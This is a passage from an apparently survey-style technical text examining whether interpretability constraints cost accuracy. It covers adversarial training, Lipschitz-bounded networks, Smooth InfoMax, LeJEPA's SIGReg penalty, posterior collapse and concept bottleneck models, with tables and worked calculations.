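|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet10 | Ordinary | 96.8% | 53.0 | −0.22 |
| PreResNet10 | Activation penalty | 90.0% | 10.3 | 0.46 |
| PreResNet10 | Jacobian penalty | 90.2% | 20.2 | 0.15 |
| PreResNet10 | Adversarial | 79.2% | 19.9 | 0.42 |
| VGG19 | Ordinary | 96.2% | 43.5 | −0.18 |
| VGG19 | Activation penalty | 93.1% | 15.0 | −0.08 |
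| VGG19 | Jacobian penalty | 92.9% | 21.9 | −0.13 |
| VGG19 | Adversarial | 94.1% | 16.7 | −0.22 |

Moshe and colleagues describe the decline in accuracy as low, but on PreResNet10 the activation penalty roughly tripled the error rate, from 3.2% to 10%. Explanations became steadier on both networks. However, a flatter network has steadier gradients almost by construction, so faithfulness is the more informative score, and it improved clearly only on PreResNet10. On VGG19, every faithfulness score stayed below zero, and adversarial training made faithfulness slightly worse.

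In a sweep over $\lambda$ on PreResNet10, a moderate penalty produced most of the gain in faithfulness. Raising $\lambda$ from 60 to 200 lowered accuracy from 93% to 90% and raised faithfulness from 0.15 to 0.38. Raising it further to 1,000 lowered accuracy to 78% and raised faithfulness by only another 0.07.

### Adversarial training and clean accuracy

Adversarial training has much better measurements of lost accuracy. At every step it looks for the small change to each input that most increases the loss, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the changed input:

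$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L_{\text{task}}(x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks of several strengths. Ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy on unaltered images.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary network under the same attack |
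|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

At the strongest setting, the error rate on clean images rose from 7.8% to 20.4%. Mixing ordinary images into the training recovered about five points of accuracy on clean images but lowered accuracy under attack by about four points.

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and prove that it is for an artificial task. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. Another $d$ features each have mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, any one of these barely predicts the label, but their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

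An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can move that average to $-0.03y$, and the same classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature, at 1 or −1, barely notices such a shift. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

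$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More data can't remove this tradeoff, because a robust classifier has to ignore features that predict the label. The resulting loss of clean accuracy is approximation error. With few training examples, adversarial training can instead raise clean accuracy, as it did on MNIST, because it also reduces estimation error.

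The effect on interpretability has weaker support. Tsipras and colleagues show that the gradients of robust networks follow the edges of objects, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. They present these gradients as pictures, without scores, and call the experiments exploratory.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

The theorem assumes a task on which no classifier is both very accurate and robust. Real images may not be like that, since people seem to classify them both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may still depend on such features.

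Yang and colleagues made the most direct objection in 2020, when they found that images of different classes in the standard benchmarks lie further apart than the usual attacks can reach, so some smooth classifier must be both accurate and robust on them. They blame the training methods for the gap, though training may still fail to find such a classifier from a limited sample. Raghunathan and colleagues, also in 2020, addressed the shortage of data by adding unlabelled images, which improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training alone. Both results suggest that much of the measured loss is estimation or optimization error, which better training could reduce.

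The lost accuracy may also matter less than it appears to. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that a network can improve its accuracy on familiar data by using any predictive correlation, including shortcuts that fail when conditions change. That argument concerns changes in the data, not deliberate attacks, but Salman and colleagues reported a related result for adversarial training in 2020. They found that robust ImageNet networks were less accurate on ImageNet but often did better than ordinary ones when reused for new classification tasks. The accuracy gap on the original task alone can therefore overstate the harm to a representation meant for reuse.

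### Clean accuracy in 2026

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the largest recent results for Lipschitz-bounded networks in *LipNeXt*. Every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and they scaled the network to two billion parameters. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly, with a guarantee that no change to the image within a given Euclidean distance alters the answer.

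| ImageNet model | Parameters | Guaranteed distance | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 0.14 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 0.14 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The main results include no unconstrained baseline, but ordinary ImageNet networks scored 74.0% in the experiments by Wong and colleagues and 77.2% in those by Wan and colleagues. These scores suggest a gap of roughly 17 to 20 points even at the smaller distance. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that distance changes each colour value by less than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

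On CIFAR-10 the gap is much smaller. A LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters reached a clean accuracy of 85.0%, and 88.2% when Hu and colleagues added artificially generated training images. A model twice the size, also trained with generated images, reached 92.7%, while Wan and colleagues' ordinary ResNet18 reached 95.0%. The improvement from extra data fits the view that part of the accuracy loss is estimation error, but the constrained network needed far more parameters than the ResNet18 to approach its accuracy.

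Hu and colleagues measured only robustness, and their guarantee doesn't extend to explanations. A Lipschitz bound limits how steep a function is, but not how suddenly its slope can change. LipNeXt's nonlinear step takes the absolute value of some entries, and the slope of $|x|$ flips from −1 to 1 at zero. A prediction can therefore be provably stable while its gradient reverses between two neighbouring inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's stability penalty targets this problem more directly, but their largest image experiments used CIFAR-10.

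Transformers are harder to constrain in this way. Unlike the other standard layers, standard attention has no fixed Lipschitz constant, so LipNeXt replaces it with an operation that shifts features between neighbouring positions. Adversarial training, however, works with attention. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that more training data lowered both clean and robust error for an image transformer on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. But the experiment treated everything before the last layer as a fixed feature extractor, so it is weak evidence of how much clean accuracy a transformer loses when all its layers are trained adversarially.

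## Smooth and complete latent spaces in self-supervised learning

The smoothness penalties for classifiers keep the output from changing too quickly with the input. To learn what a hidden layer encodes, researchers also need smoothness in the opposite direction, so that a small change to a latent vector makes only a small change to the input it represents. They usually study this with a decoder, a second network that turns latent vectors back into sounds or images. They change one dimension, decode the result, and look or listen for the difference.

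Decoding an altered latent vector can fail if the vector lands where no input has a code, because the decoder was not trained on such vectors and may output noise. A latent space is complete if the region in use has no such gaps, so that any point in it decodes to something meaningful. This is different from the completeness that the DCI scores measure. The KL penalty of a VAE encourages both smoothness and completeness, but it usually acts on a single layer. *Smooth InfoMax* (Denoodt, de Boer and Oramas, 2024) applies the same penalty at several depths of a network that trains without labels or a decoder.

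### From Greedy InfoMax to Smooth InfoMax

Smooth InfoMax (SIM) extends Greedy InfoMax (GIM), an earlier method by Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling. GIM cuts a speech recording into short patches and passes them through a stack of modules, each made of a few convolutional layers. Each module trains on its own loss, and no gradient passes between modules, so they can train on separate machines. GIM relies on neighbouring patches sharing slowly changing properties, such as the speaker's voice, which random patches from other recordings usually don't share.

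Each module learns to pick out the patch that really comes $k$ steps later. If $z_t$ is the module's code for patch $t$, it scores a candidate code $z_j$ by

$$f_k(z_j, z_t) = \exp(z_j^\top W_k z_t),$$

where $W_k$ is a learned matrix. The contrastive loss, known as InfoNCE, compares the score of the true patch with the scores of all the candidates:

$$L_{\text{NCE}} = -\sum_k \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{f_k(z_{t+k}, z_t)}{\sum_j f_k(z_j, z_t)}\right].$$

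If the true patch scores 8 and three random ones score 1 each, the loss for that step is $-\ln(8/11)$, or 0.32 nats. If all four score the same, the loss is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats.

SIM makes two changes. Each module now draws its code from a Gaussian, as a VAE's encoder does. Each module's loss also gains a KL penalty:

$$L_{\text{SIM}} = L_{\text{NCE}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

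where $q(z_t)$ is the distribution of codes for that one patch. With $\beta = 0$, training could shrink the noise towards zero, which would turn SIM back into something very close to GIM. That makes GIM a reasonable unconstrained baseline, although any comparison between them changes the noise and the penalty together.

### Accuracy with and without the penalty

Denoodt and colleagues used an artificial dataset of 851 recordings. One person says three-syllable nonsense words, such as "gi-ga-bu", built from nine possible syllables. Linear probes on the frozen networks gave these results:

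| Probe | GIM | SIM | Accuracy gap (points) | Rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel | 95.24% | 92.58% | 2.66 | 56% |
| Syllable | 50.0% | 44.53% | 5.47 | 11% |

SIM did worse on both tasks. Denoodt and colleagues call its performance competitive, although it made over 50% more errors on vowels. The vowel gap is the less certain of the two, because it amounts to about 14 of the 513 test syllables and is only slightly larger than the reported spread of SIM's score (2.06 points).

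On syllables, GIM scored 33 points below the same network trained on labels, which reached 83.32%, and SIM scored a further 5.5 points lower. Most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from training without labels rather than from SIM's constraint. The contrastive loss favours features that neighbouring patches share, and consonants are too short to span many patches. On vowels, which last longer, both GIM and SIM scored higher than the supervised network's 91.19%.

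The penalty had its largest effect early in the network. A vowel probe on the first module's output scored 95.94% for GIM and 87.5% for SIM. On the second module, SIM scored slightly higher, at 93.44% to GIM's 92.81%. SIM's second module receives the speech only through its first, so the first probably holds some vowel information that a linear probe can't read. This makes SIM's first module harder for researchers to inspect than GIM's.

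Denoodt and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, the largest value that didn't make the codes useless, so a weaker penalty might have lowered accuracy less. Their data was also just one voice saying nonsense words, and the accuracy gaps could be quite different for natural speech.

### Interpolation and concentrated codes

Denoodt and colleagues tested smoothness by training a decoder on the third module's codes for the artificial words, then decoding points on the straight line between the codes for "bidi" and "baga". The waveform changed gradually, without obvious nonsense. When they decoded the codes of real recordings, the vowels came out correctly but the consonants were often unclear or wrong, in line with the poor syllable scores.

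A gradual change is weak evidence by itself, because a decoder is a continuous function and its output changes gradually along a short enough stretch of any latent space. A better test would be to decode the same interpolation from GIM and ask listeners which sounds they can recognise.

A second experiment does include GIM, along with contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which uses the same contrastive loss but trains the whole network at once. The researchers took the codes of two sounds and found the dimensions in which they differed most. They copied only those dimensions from the target's code into the starting sound's code and decoded the result. An error of 0% means that the decoder produced the target sound, and 100% means that the starting sound had not changed. These are the errors for the third module, which has 512 dimensions:

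| Dimensions copied | CPC | GIM | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.9% | 96.6% | 77.6% |
| 32 | 88.7% | 89.3% | 39.9% |
| 64 | 82.2% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| 128 | 70.7% | 65.2% | 17.6% |
| 256 | 44.3% | 31.8% | 7.7% |

SIM needed about 64 dimensions to get as close as GIM did with 256. The difference was larger in the first module, where copying eight dimensions gave an error of 37.4% for SIM and 97.6% for GIM. The second and third modules showed a similar pattern in a vowel classifier's weights, which were near zero for more of SIM's dimensions than of GIM's.

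This helps anyone who has to inspect the dimensions one by one, and it follows fairly directly from the penalty, which grows with every dimension that carries information. But the error is measured between two decoded sounds, not against the original recording, so a code that has dropped the consonants has less to change and scores better. Concentrating information in few dimensions also doesn't separate it, and a single SIM dimension could still respond to both vowel and pitch. Denoodt and colleagues cite the β-VAE's reputation for disentanglement, but the experiments of Mathieu and colleagues call that reputation into question.

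### Is the space complete?

Denoodt and colleagues present both coverage and smoothness as conjectures. They expect coverage because repeated encodings of one patch fill a region around its mean, whereas GIM encodes each patch as a single point. The KL penalty pulls these regions towards the origin, which makes gaps between them less likely. For smoothness, they argue that a code may land anywhere in its region, so the loss stays low only if codes throughout the region get similar scores.

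These are reasons to expect fewer gaps, but they don't guarantee a complete space. The penalty has a small weight, and a module can keep two regions small and far apart wherever that lowers the contrastive loss by more than it raises the weighted penalty.

The picture of regions packed around the origin is also misleading in high dimensions. A draw from a standard 512-dimensional Gaussian almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{512}$, or 22.6. Even if the codes matched the prior perfectly, they would lie in a thin shell at that distance, with practically none near the centre. The midpoint between two independent draws has a length of about 16, well inside the shell. If a decoder handles such midpoints well, it is probably because the decoder is smooth or ignores most of the dimensions, not because the training codes covered that area. Decoding random draws from the prior would test completeness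 more directly.

Denoodt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "the enforced completeness of these latent spaces" lets a decoder produce meaningful outputs. Completeness would make the spaces more interpretable, but it wouldn't necessarily recover any of the lost accuracy, and the probe results show no sign that it does.

### What the KL term charges for

Completeness might still not reduce accuracy, since something else in the penalty could be causing the gap. The average KL term has two parts, the information in the code and the mismatch with the prior, and only the mismatch concerns coverage.

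Take one dimension whose means vary across the dataset as a Gaussian with variance 0.9, and let the encoder add noise with variance 0.1. The codes then have a total variance of 1 and match the standard Gaussian exactly, so there are no gaps. The average charge is still

$$\tfrac12\,(0.9 + 0.1 - \ln 0.1 - 1) = 1.15 \text{ nats},$$

and because the mismatch is zero, all of it is a charge for information. Other divisions of the same total variance give the same perfect coverage:

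| Variance of the means (signal) | Variance of the noise | Mismatch with the prior | Average KL charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 nats |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.15 nats |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 2.30 nats |

A complete space can therefore hold a lot of information about the input or none, and coverage need not lower accuracy. The KL penalty lowers accuracy because it pushes the space towards the top row. At $\beta = 0.01$, a module keeps a detail only if each nat used to encode it lowers the contrastive loss by more than 0.01. Encoding a brief consonant may not lower the loss that much for a module trained only to recognise the next few patches, even though a syllable probe would use it.

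Smoothness is harder to get without a trade-off, because the noise that forces neighbouring codes to behave alike also limits how much information one dimension can carry. This limit is not severe in a wide layer. Telling nine syllables apart takes 2.2 nats, which two dimensions at 1.15 nats each could hold in principle, and each of SIM's modules has 512 dimensions.

### Posterior collapse

The top row of the table describes posterior collapse, which *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines as the state in which the distribution of codes equals the prior for every input. Coverage is then perfect, but a probe trained on the codes can do no better than guessing, so coverage alone is not enough to judge a latent space.

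In simple models there is an exact threshold. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) derives it for a β-VAE with Gaussian outputs. Let $\xi_i^2$ be the variance of the data along its $i$-th main direction and $\sigma'^2$ the variance that the decoder assumes for its errors. The whole code collapses if

$$\beta\sigma'^2 > \max_i \xi_i^2.$$

In a linear model, the same comparison determines which directions are kept. If the directions have variances of 9, 4 and 1, and $\sigma'^2 = 1$, then $\beta = 2$ removes the third, $\beta = 5$ also removes the second, and any $\beta$ above 9 removes all three. In one experiment with eight latent dimensions, the KL term reached zero at a $\beta$ of about 22. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) found collapse on MNIST at a $\beta$ of about 5. It also found that changing the variance of the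 prior doesn't prevent collapse, but a small enough $\beta$ always does.

Researchers disagree about what causes collapse. The 2019 work describes it as a bad local optimum that training falls into. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) argues that it comes mainly from the model and the data. If the best-fitting model can explain the inputs equally well whatever the latent code is, better training will not make the code informative.

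For SIM, the local-optimum account looks more plausible, because a weak signal lowers its contrastive loss less than it would lower a reconstruction loss. Suppose one dimension carries a signal of standard deviation $s$ amid noise of variance 1. The signal helps only if it appears in both of the codes that the module compares, so it raises the expected score of a true pair by only $Ws^2$, while the noise adds about $W^2/2$ to the loss. The best choice is $W = s^2$, which lowers the loss by roughly $s^4/2$ per predicted step. The KL term adds $\beta s^2/2$, which exceeds this reduction for any positive $\beta$ when $s is small enough. A module that starts with weak signals can therefore collapse even if a strong signal would lower the contrastive loss by far more than it raised the KL term. A larger $\beta$ makes this happen from a wider range of starting points.

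This rough calculation suggests that SIM might tolerate a stronger penalty if $\beta$ started at zero and rose once the modules had learned something. The limit of 0.01 would then come from the training procedure, and the measured accuracy gap would include some optimization error.

Stacked penalties also create a risk that collapse at one level will disable others. In VAEs with several layers of latent variables, *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) conjectures that a complete collapse at one level makes the levels above it inactive. SIM isn't a VAE, but a collapse in its first module would be at least as bad, because every later module would receive only noise.

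### Matching only the overall distribution

If the penalty on information causes the damage, a method could drop it and penalise only the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. *Var-JEPA* (Gögl and Yau, 2026) draws this distinction between a VAE-style penalty, which pulls the codes of each input towards the prior, and penalties that apply only to the codes of many inputs together.

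The best-known penalty of the second kind comes from *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025). A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns by predicting the code of one view of an input, such as a crop of a photograph, from the code of another view. The network could solve this task trivially by giving every input the same code. Most earlier methods prevent this with devices such as a second, slowly updated copy of the network. LeJEPA instead adds a penalty when the codes in each batch don't look like draws from a standard Gaussian.

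Comparing two distributions in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so the penalty, called SIGReg, compares them along random lines. For each random direction $a$, it projects the $N$ codes onto $a$ and measures how far the results are from a one-dimensional standard Gaussian:

$$\text{SIGReg} = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathbb{A}} N\int \left|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N e^{\,i t\, a^\top z_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 w(t)\,dt.$$

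The average inside the bars is the characteristic function of the projected codes, which determines their distribution, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian. The weight $w(t)$ keeps the integral finite. If the projections match a standard Gaussian in every direction, so does the full distribution of the codes. The full loss is $(1-\lambda)$ times the disagreement between views plus $\lambda$ times SIGReg, and the recommended $\lambda$ is 0.05.

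LeJEPA's encoder adds no noise, so it covers the space without any limit on information. It also can't use noise to spread out its codes, as SIM can, so it has to give different inputs different codes. But noise also encourages smoothness. Without it, an encoder could fill the space and still put unrelated inputs side by side, and only the agreement between views discourages this.

Replacing SIM's KL term with SIGReg, while keeping the noise at the same level, would show how much of the accuracy gap comes from penalizing information. Comparing SIM with LeJEPA can't isolate this effect because they differ in too many other ways.

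### Why a Gaussian should help later tasks

Balestriero and LeCun argue that using the whole latent space evenly raises accuracy, because nobody knows in advance which tasks will use the representations. They prove that among distributions with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian, which is the same in every direction, gives the lowest worst-case error for several kinds of simple predictor trained on the representations.

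An L2 penalty of 0.2 per training example shrinks a linear probe's weight along a direction with variance $v$ to a fraction $v/(v+0.2)$ of its ideal value. If two directions both have variance 1, the probe keeps 83% of its ideal weight along each. If their variances are 1.8 and 0.2, it keeps 90% along the first and 50% along the second. Equal variances are the safe choice if the label might depend on either direction, but unequal variances are better if labels usually depend on the higher-variance direction.

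They show that uneven variances make the weights of probes without a penalty less certain. But rescaling a dimension doesn't change such a probe's predictions, so less certain weights don't mean less accurate predictions on data of the same kind.

Several papers question the assumption that all directions are equally likely to matter. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) shows that the best distribution depends on the expected mix of tasks and is isotropic only if that mix favours no direction. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) derives how much isotropy loses when the structure of the tasks is known, but adds that no other fixed shape is the natural choice when that structure is unknown. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) lets training set a separate variance for each dimension, within a limit. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) lists further proposals, including a uniform distribution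 on a sphere and a Gaussian with its negative values removed, which resembles the non-negative codes of Wang and colleagues.

### Does fuller use of the space raise accuracy?

With a large image transformer (ViT-H/14), LeJEPA reached 79% on ImageNet in a linear probe. Balestriero and LeCun say it consistently outperforms I-JEPA, an earlier method without a target distribution. On eight other image datasets with all labels available, a LeJEPA model with 304 million parameters averaged 79.5%, compared with 78.5% for an I-JEPA model twice its size that trained for three times as many passes through the data. But with one labelled example per class, I-JEPA was slightly ahead, at 30.2% to 29.6%. An improved version of I-JEPA beat the same LeJEPA model in both settings.

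They also found that runs with lower training loss tended to have higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 across many training runs. This doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the loss also depends on the agreement between views, and longer or better training can improve coverage, agreement and accuracy together.

Their tests of layer width are more informative. As in non-negative contrastive learning, the constraint acts on a projector, while the probe here reads the encoder's output. With other settings fixed, accuracy was 75.65% with a 64-dimensional projector and 74.79% with a 1,024-dimensional one, so the larger space gave no benefit.

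Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that LeJEPA's codes don't fill the latent space anyway. They built batches of 256 codes with 64 dimensions, confined the codes to fewer dimensions and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. The statistical test behind SIGReg accepted every batch that used only 48 dimensions and 90% of those that used only 32, because of sampling noise. When codes use 48 of 64 dimensions, their true variance differs from one random direction to another, and these differences have a variance of 0.010. Variance estimates from 256 draws of a perfect Gaussian have a variance of about 0.008, so the two cases look much alike. Testing more directions doesn't help, but larger batches do. In real training, the effective number of dimensions in LeJEPA's codes stayed far below the number available.

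They then wrote a stricter penalty. A vector follows an isotropic Gaussian if its length has the right distribution, its direction is uniform, and length and direction are independent. Penalising each condition separately gave these results on ImageNet-100, averaged over three seeds:

| Penalty | Linear probe accuracy | Dependence between length and direction |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
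| All three conditions | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| Length and direction only | 81.00% | 114.7 |

Enforcing the Gaussian more strictly raised accuracy by one point, which supports the idea that fuller use of the space helps. Dropping the independence condition raised it by another point. Without that condition, the codes no longer have to be Gaussian, but they must still spread over all directions, and Das and Chaudhari prove that they can't collapse. The evidence therefore favours using every direction over matching a particular distribution, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the new penalties also differ from SIGReg in how they are computed and how strongly they act during training.

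The independence condition lowers accuracy because it conflicts with the requirement that views of an image agree. If an image's code has length $\rho$ and its views disagree in direction by $D$, the disagreement term is proportional to $\rho^2 D$. Suppose a clear image has $D = 1$, an ambiguous one has $D = 4$, and one code must have length 1 and the other length 2. If the clear image gets the longer code, $\rho^2 D$ sums to $4 \times 1 + 1 \times 4 = 8$. If the ambiguous image gets it, the sum is $1 \times 1 + 4 \times 4 = 17$. Training therefore favors shorter codes for ambiguous images, but a strict Gaussian target prevents this.

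Methods with no target distribution still lead on ImageNet. With the same size of transformer and 400 passes through the data, Das and Chaudhari's final method, PolarReg, scored 76.7%, while two older methods, DINO and iBOT, scored 78.2% and 79.8%. High accuracy therefore doesn't require an explicit penalty to encourage coverage of the space, but the comparison doesn't show that coverage lowers accuracy, because DINO and iBOT also rely on more elaborate training procedures.

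Filling the space also does not make it readable. Like the β-VAE's standard prior, SIGReg's target is unchanged by rotation, so it does not encourage each dimension to represent one property. PolarReg's penalty is also unchanged by rotation, but relaxing the Gaussian target did produce one quantity that a person can use, the length of the code. The probe correctly classified 76.7% of all ImageNet validation images and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest codes, so code length works as a confidence score that needs no labels.

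## Concept bottlenecks and the completeness of the concept set

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each unit stands for a named concept chosen before training, such as "red wing" or "curved beak". The network predicts these concepts from the input and then predicts the label from the concepts alone. Its accuracy therefore depends on whether the chosen concepts include everything needed to predict the label.

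### The original design

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea for modern networks. They resize one layer of an ordinary network to $k$ units, one per concept. The layers up to that point form a function $g$ from the input to the concepts, and the layers after it form a function $f$ from the concepts to the label. Joint training minimises two losses together:

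$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k} L_C\big(g_j(x), c_j\big).$$

The first loss measures errors in the label $y$, and the second measures errors in the concepts $c_j$, so somebody has to annotate every training example with all $k$ concepts. In sequential training, $g$ learns the concepts first, and $f$ then learns to predict the label from $g$'s output. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concepts instead.

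Koh and colleagues tested these methods on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 bird species in CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes.

| Training | X-rays, typical error in grade (RMSE) | Birds, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% |
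| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% |

On the birds, the bottleneck raised the number of errors by 14% with joint training and 39% with sequential training. Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck competitive and write that they saw no trade-off overall. That description is fair for the X-rays but not for the birds. Joint training did better on the birds partly because it can adjust the concept scores to suit the label, and the chosen $\lambda$ of 0.01 put little weight on predicting the concepts correctly.

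On the X-rays the bottleneck improved accuracy slightly, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts probably omit little. Koh and colleagues also analyse a linear model in which the label depends on the $d$ inputs only through the $k$ concepts. With plenty of data, the estimation error of an independently trained bottleneck, divided by that of an ordinary regression, is at most

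$$1 - s\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right),$$

where $s$ is the label's share of the combined noise variance of label and concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and ten times as much noise variance in the label as in the concepts, $s$ is 0.91 and the ratio is 0.1, so the bottleneck removes 90% of the estimation error. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, it removes only about half. The analysis assumes that the concepts omit nothing, so the bottleneck adds no approximation error.

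A bottleneck can also help when the test data differ from the training data. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto a particular type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, compared with 48% for the joint bottleneck. Because several species share each attribute, the backgrounds predicted the attributes less well than they predicted the species.

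### What the concepts leave out

A predictor that receives only the true concepts can't distinguish two inputs with the same concepts. If the concepts are yes-or-no values, its accuracy is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\max_y\, p(y\,|\,c)\Big],$$

which is the result of always choosing the most common label for each combination of concepts. Suppose that 20 of 200 equally common species form ten pairs with identical attributes. The predictor can do no better than guess within each pair, so it gets half of those birds wrong, and its accuracy can't exceed 95%. The missing five points are approximation error.

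The ceiling also depends on how the concepts are labelled. In the original CUB data, one annotator per photograph recorded which attributes were present. Koh and colleagues replaced these noisy labels with a majority vote for each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled "black wings", even in photographs where the wings are hidden.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on the attributes annotated for each photograph, and the best one identified 37.5% of the birds. That is far below the accuracy of over 70% commonly reported for concept bottlenecks on CUB, though it isn't a strict ceiling, since the annotations contain errors and a network may detect finer differences than a yes or no can record. With the majority-vote labels, every species has its own combination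 of the same 112 attributes, so a lookup table could identify all 200 species perfectly. Whether the concept set is complete therefore depends on which labels are used.

### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned completeness into a number. They start with a trained network $f$ and split it at some layer, so that $h$ is the part after the split. Each concept is a direction in that layer, and the concept scores $v(x)$ measure how strongly an input points in each direction. A small additional network $q$ tries to rebuild the layer's activations from the scores, and $h$ then makes a prediction from the result. The score is

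$$\eta = \frac{\max_q \Pr\big[h(q(v(x))) \text{ gives the right label}\big] - a_r}{\Pr\big[f(x) \text{ gives the right label}\big] - a_r},$$

where $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. If the concepts alone give 82% accuracy, the full model reaches 90% and guessing gets 10%, then

$$\eta = \frac{0.82 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.9.$$

Even with a completeness score of 0.9, the error rate in this example rises from 10% to 18%. The 37.5% accuracy from CUB's true annotations and the 82.5% accuracy of Koh and colleagues' ordinary network give a score of roughly $(37.5 - 0.5)/(82.5 - 0.5) = 0.45$, though the two figures come from different studies.

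A concept's contribution depends on which others are present, so a designer can't always judge it by itself. The last missing concept may matter as much as all the others together. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a label for whether an odd number of $m$ coins landed heads. Knowing all the coins gives a completeness score of 1, but knowing all except one gives 0, because the label still depends on the last coin, which lands heads half the time.

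Computing the score requires training $q$, which *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) notes can take a long time. A more serious limitation for a concept bottleneck is that the score measures how much a flexible network can extract from the concept scores, which may include information unrelated to the concepts' names. Yeh and colleagues warn that if the score is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may be relying on something else.

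### Adding concepts until little is missing

The most direct way to recover accuracy is to add the missing concepts. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, automate this for text classifiers with a method called CT-CBM:

1. A small language model lists the topics of every training text, and a clustering algorithm groups similar topics into candidate concepts.
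2. The method ranks the candidates by how much they influence an existing classifier and adds them to the bottleneck in that order.
3. A residual, like the one in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, trains alongside the bottleneck and supplies whatever the concepts lack.
4. When the residual's importance stops falling, the method stops adding concepts and removes the residual.

The table gives results for BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Concept detection is measured by an F1 score, which is low if the model misses many of the concepts in a text or reports many that are absent.

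| Dataset | Original classifier | CT-CBM | Concepts used | Concept detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0% | 90.6% | 11 | 63% |
| DBpedia | 99.4% | 99.3% | 10 | 61% |
| Movie genres | 91.7% | 90.6% | 11 | 53% |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 57.5% | 13 | 51–53% |

The gap between CT-CBM and the original classifier was about a point or less on three datasets and 5.2 points on medical abstracts. Bhan and colleagues write that CT-CBM systematically reaches the original classifier's performance, but the medical result contradicts this. A rival method with 57 concepts scored 61.4% on the same abstracts, so a longer list of concepts can capture some of the information CT-CBM missed.

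The stopping rule may also declare the set complete too early. For each class, the residual's importance is the size of its contribution divided by the total size of all contributions:

$$I = \frac{|r|}{|r| + \sum_j |a_j c_j|},$$

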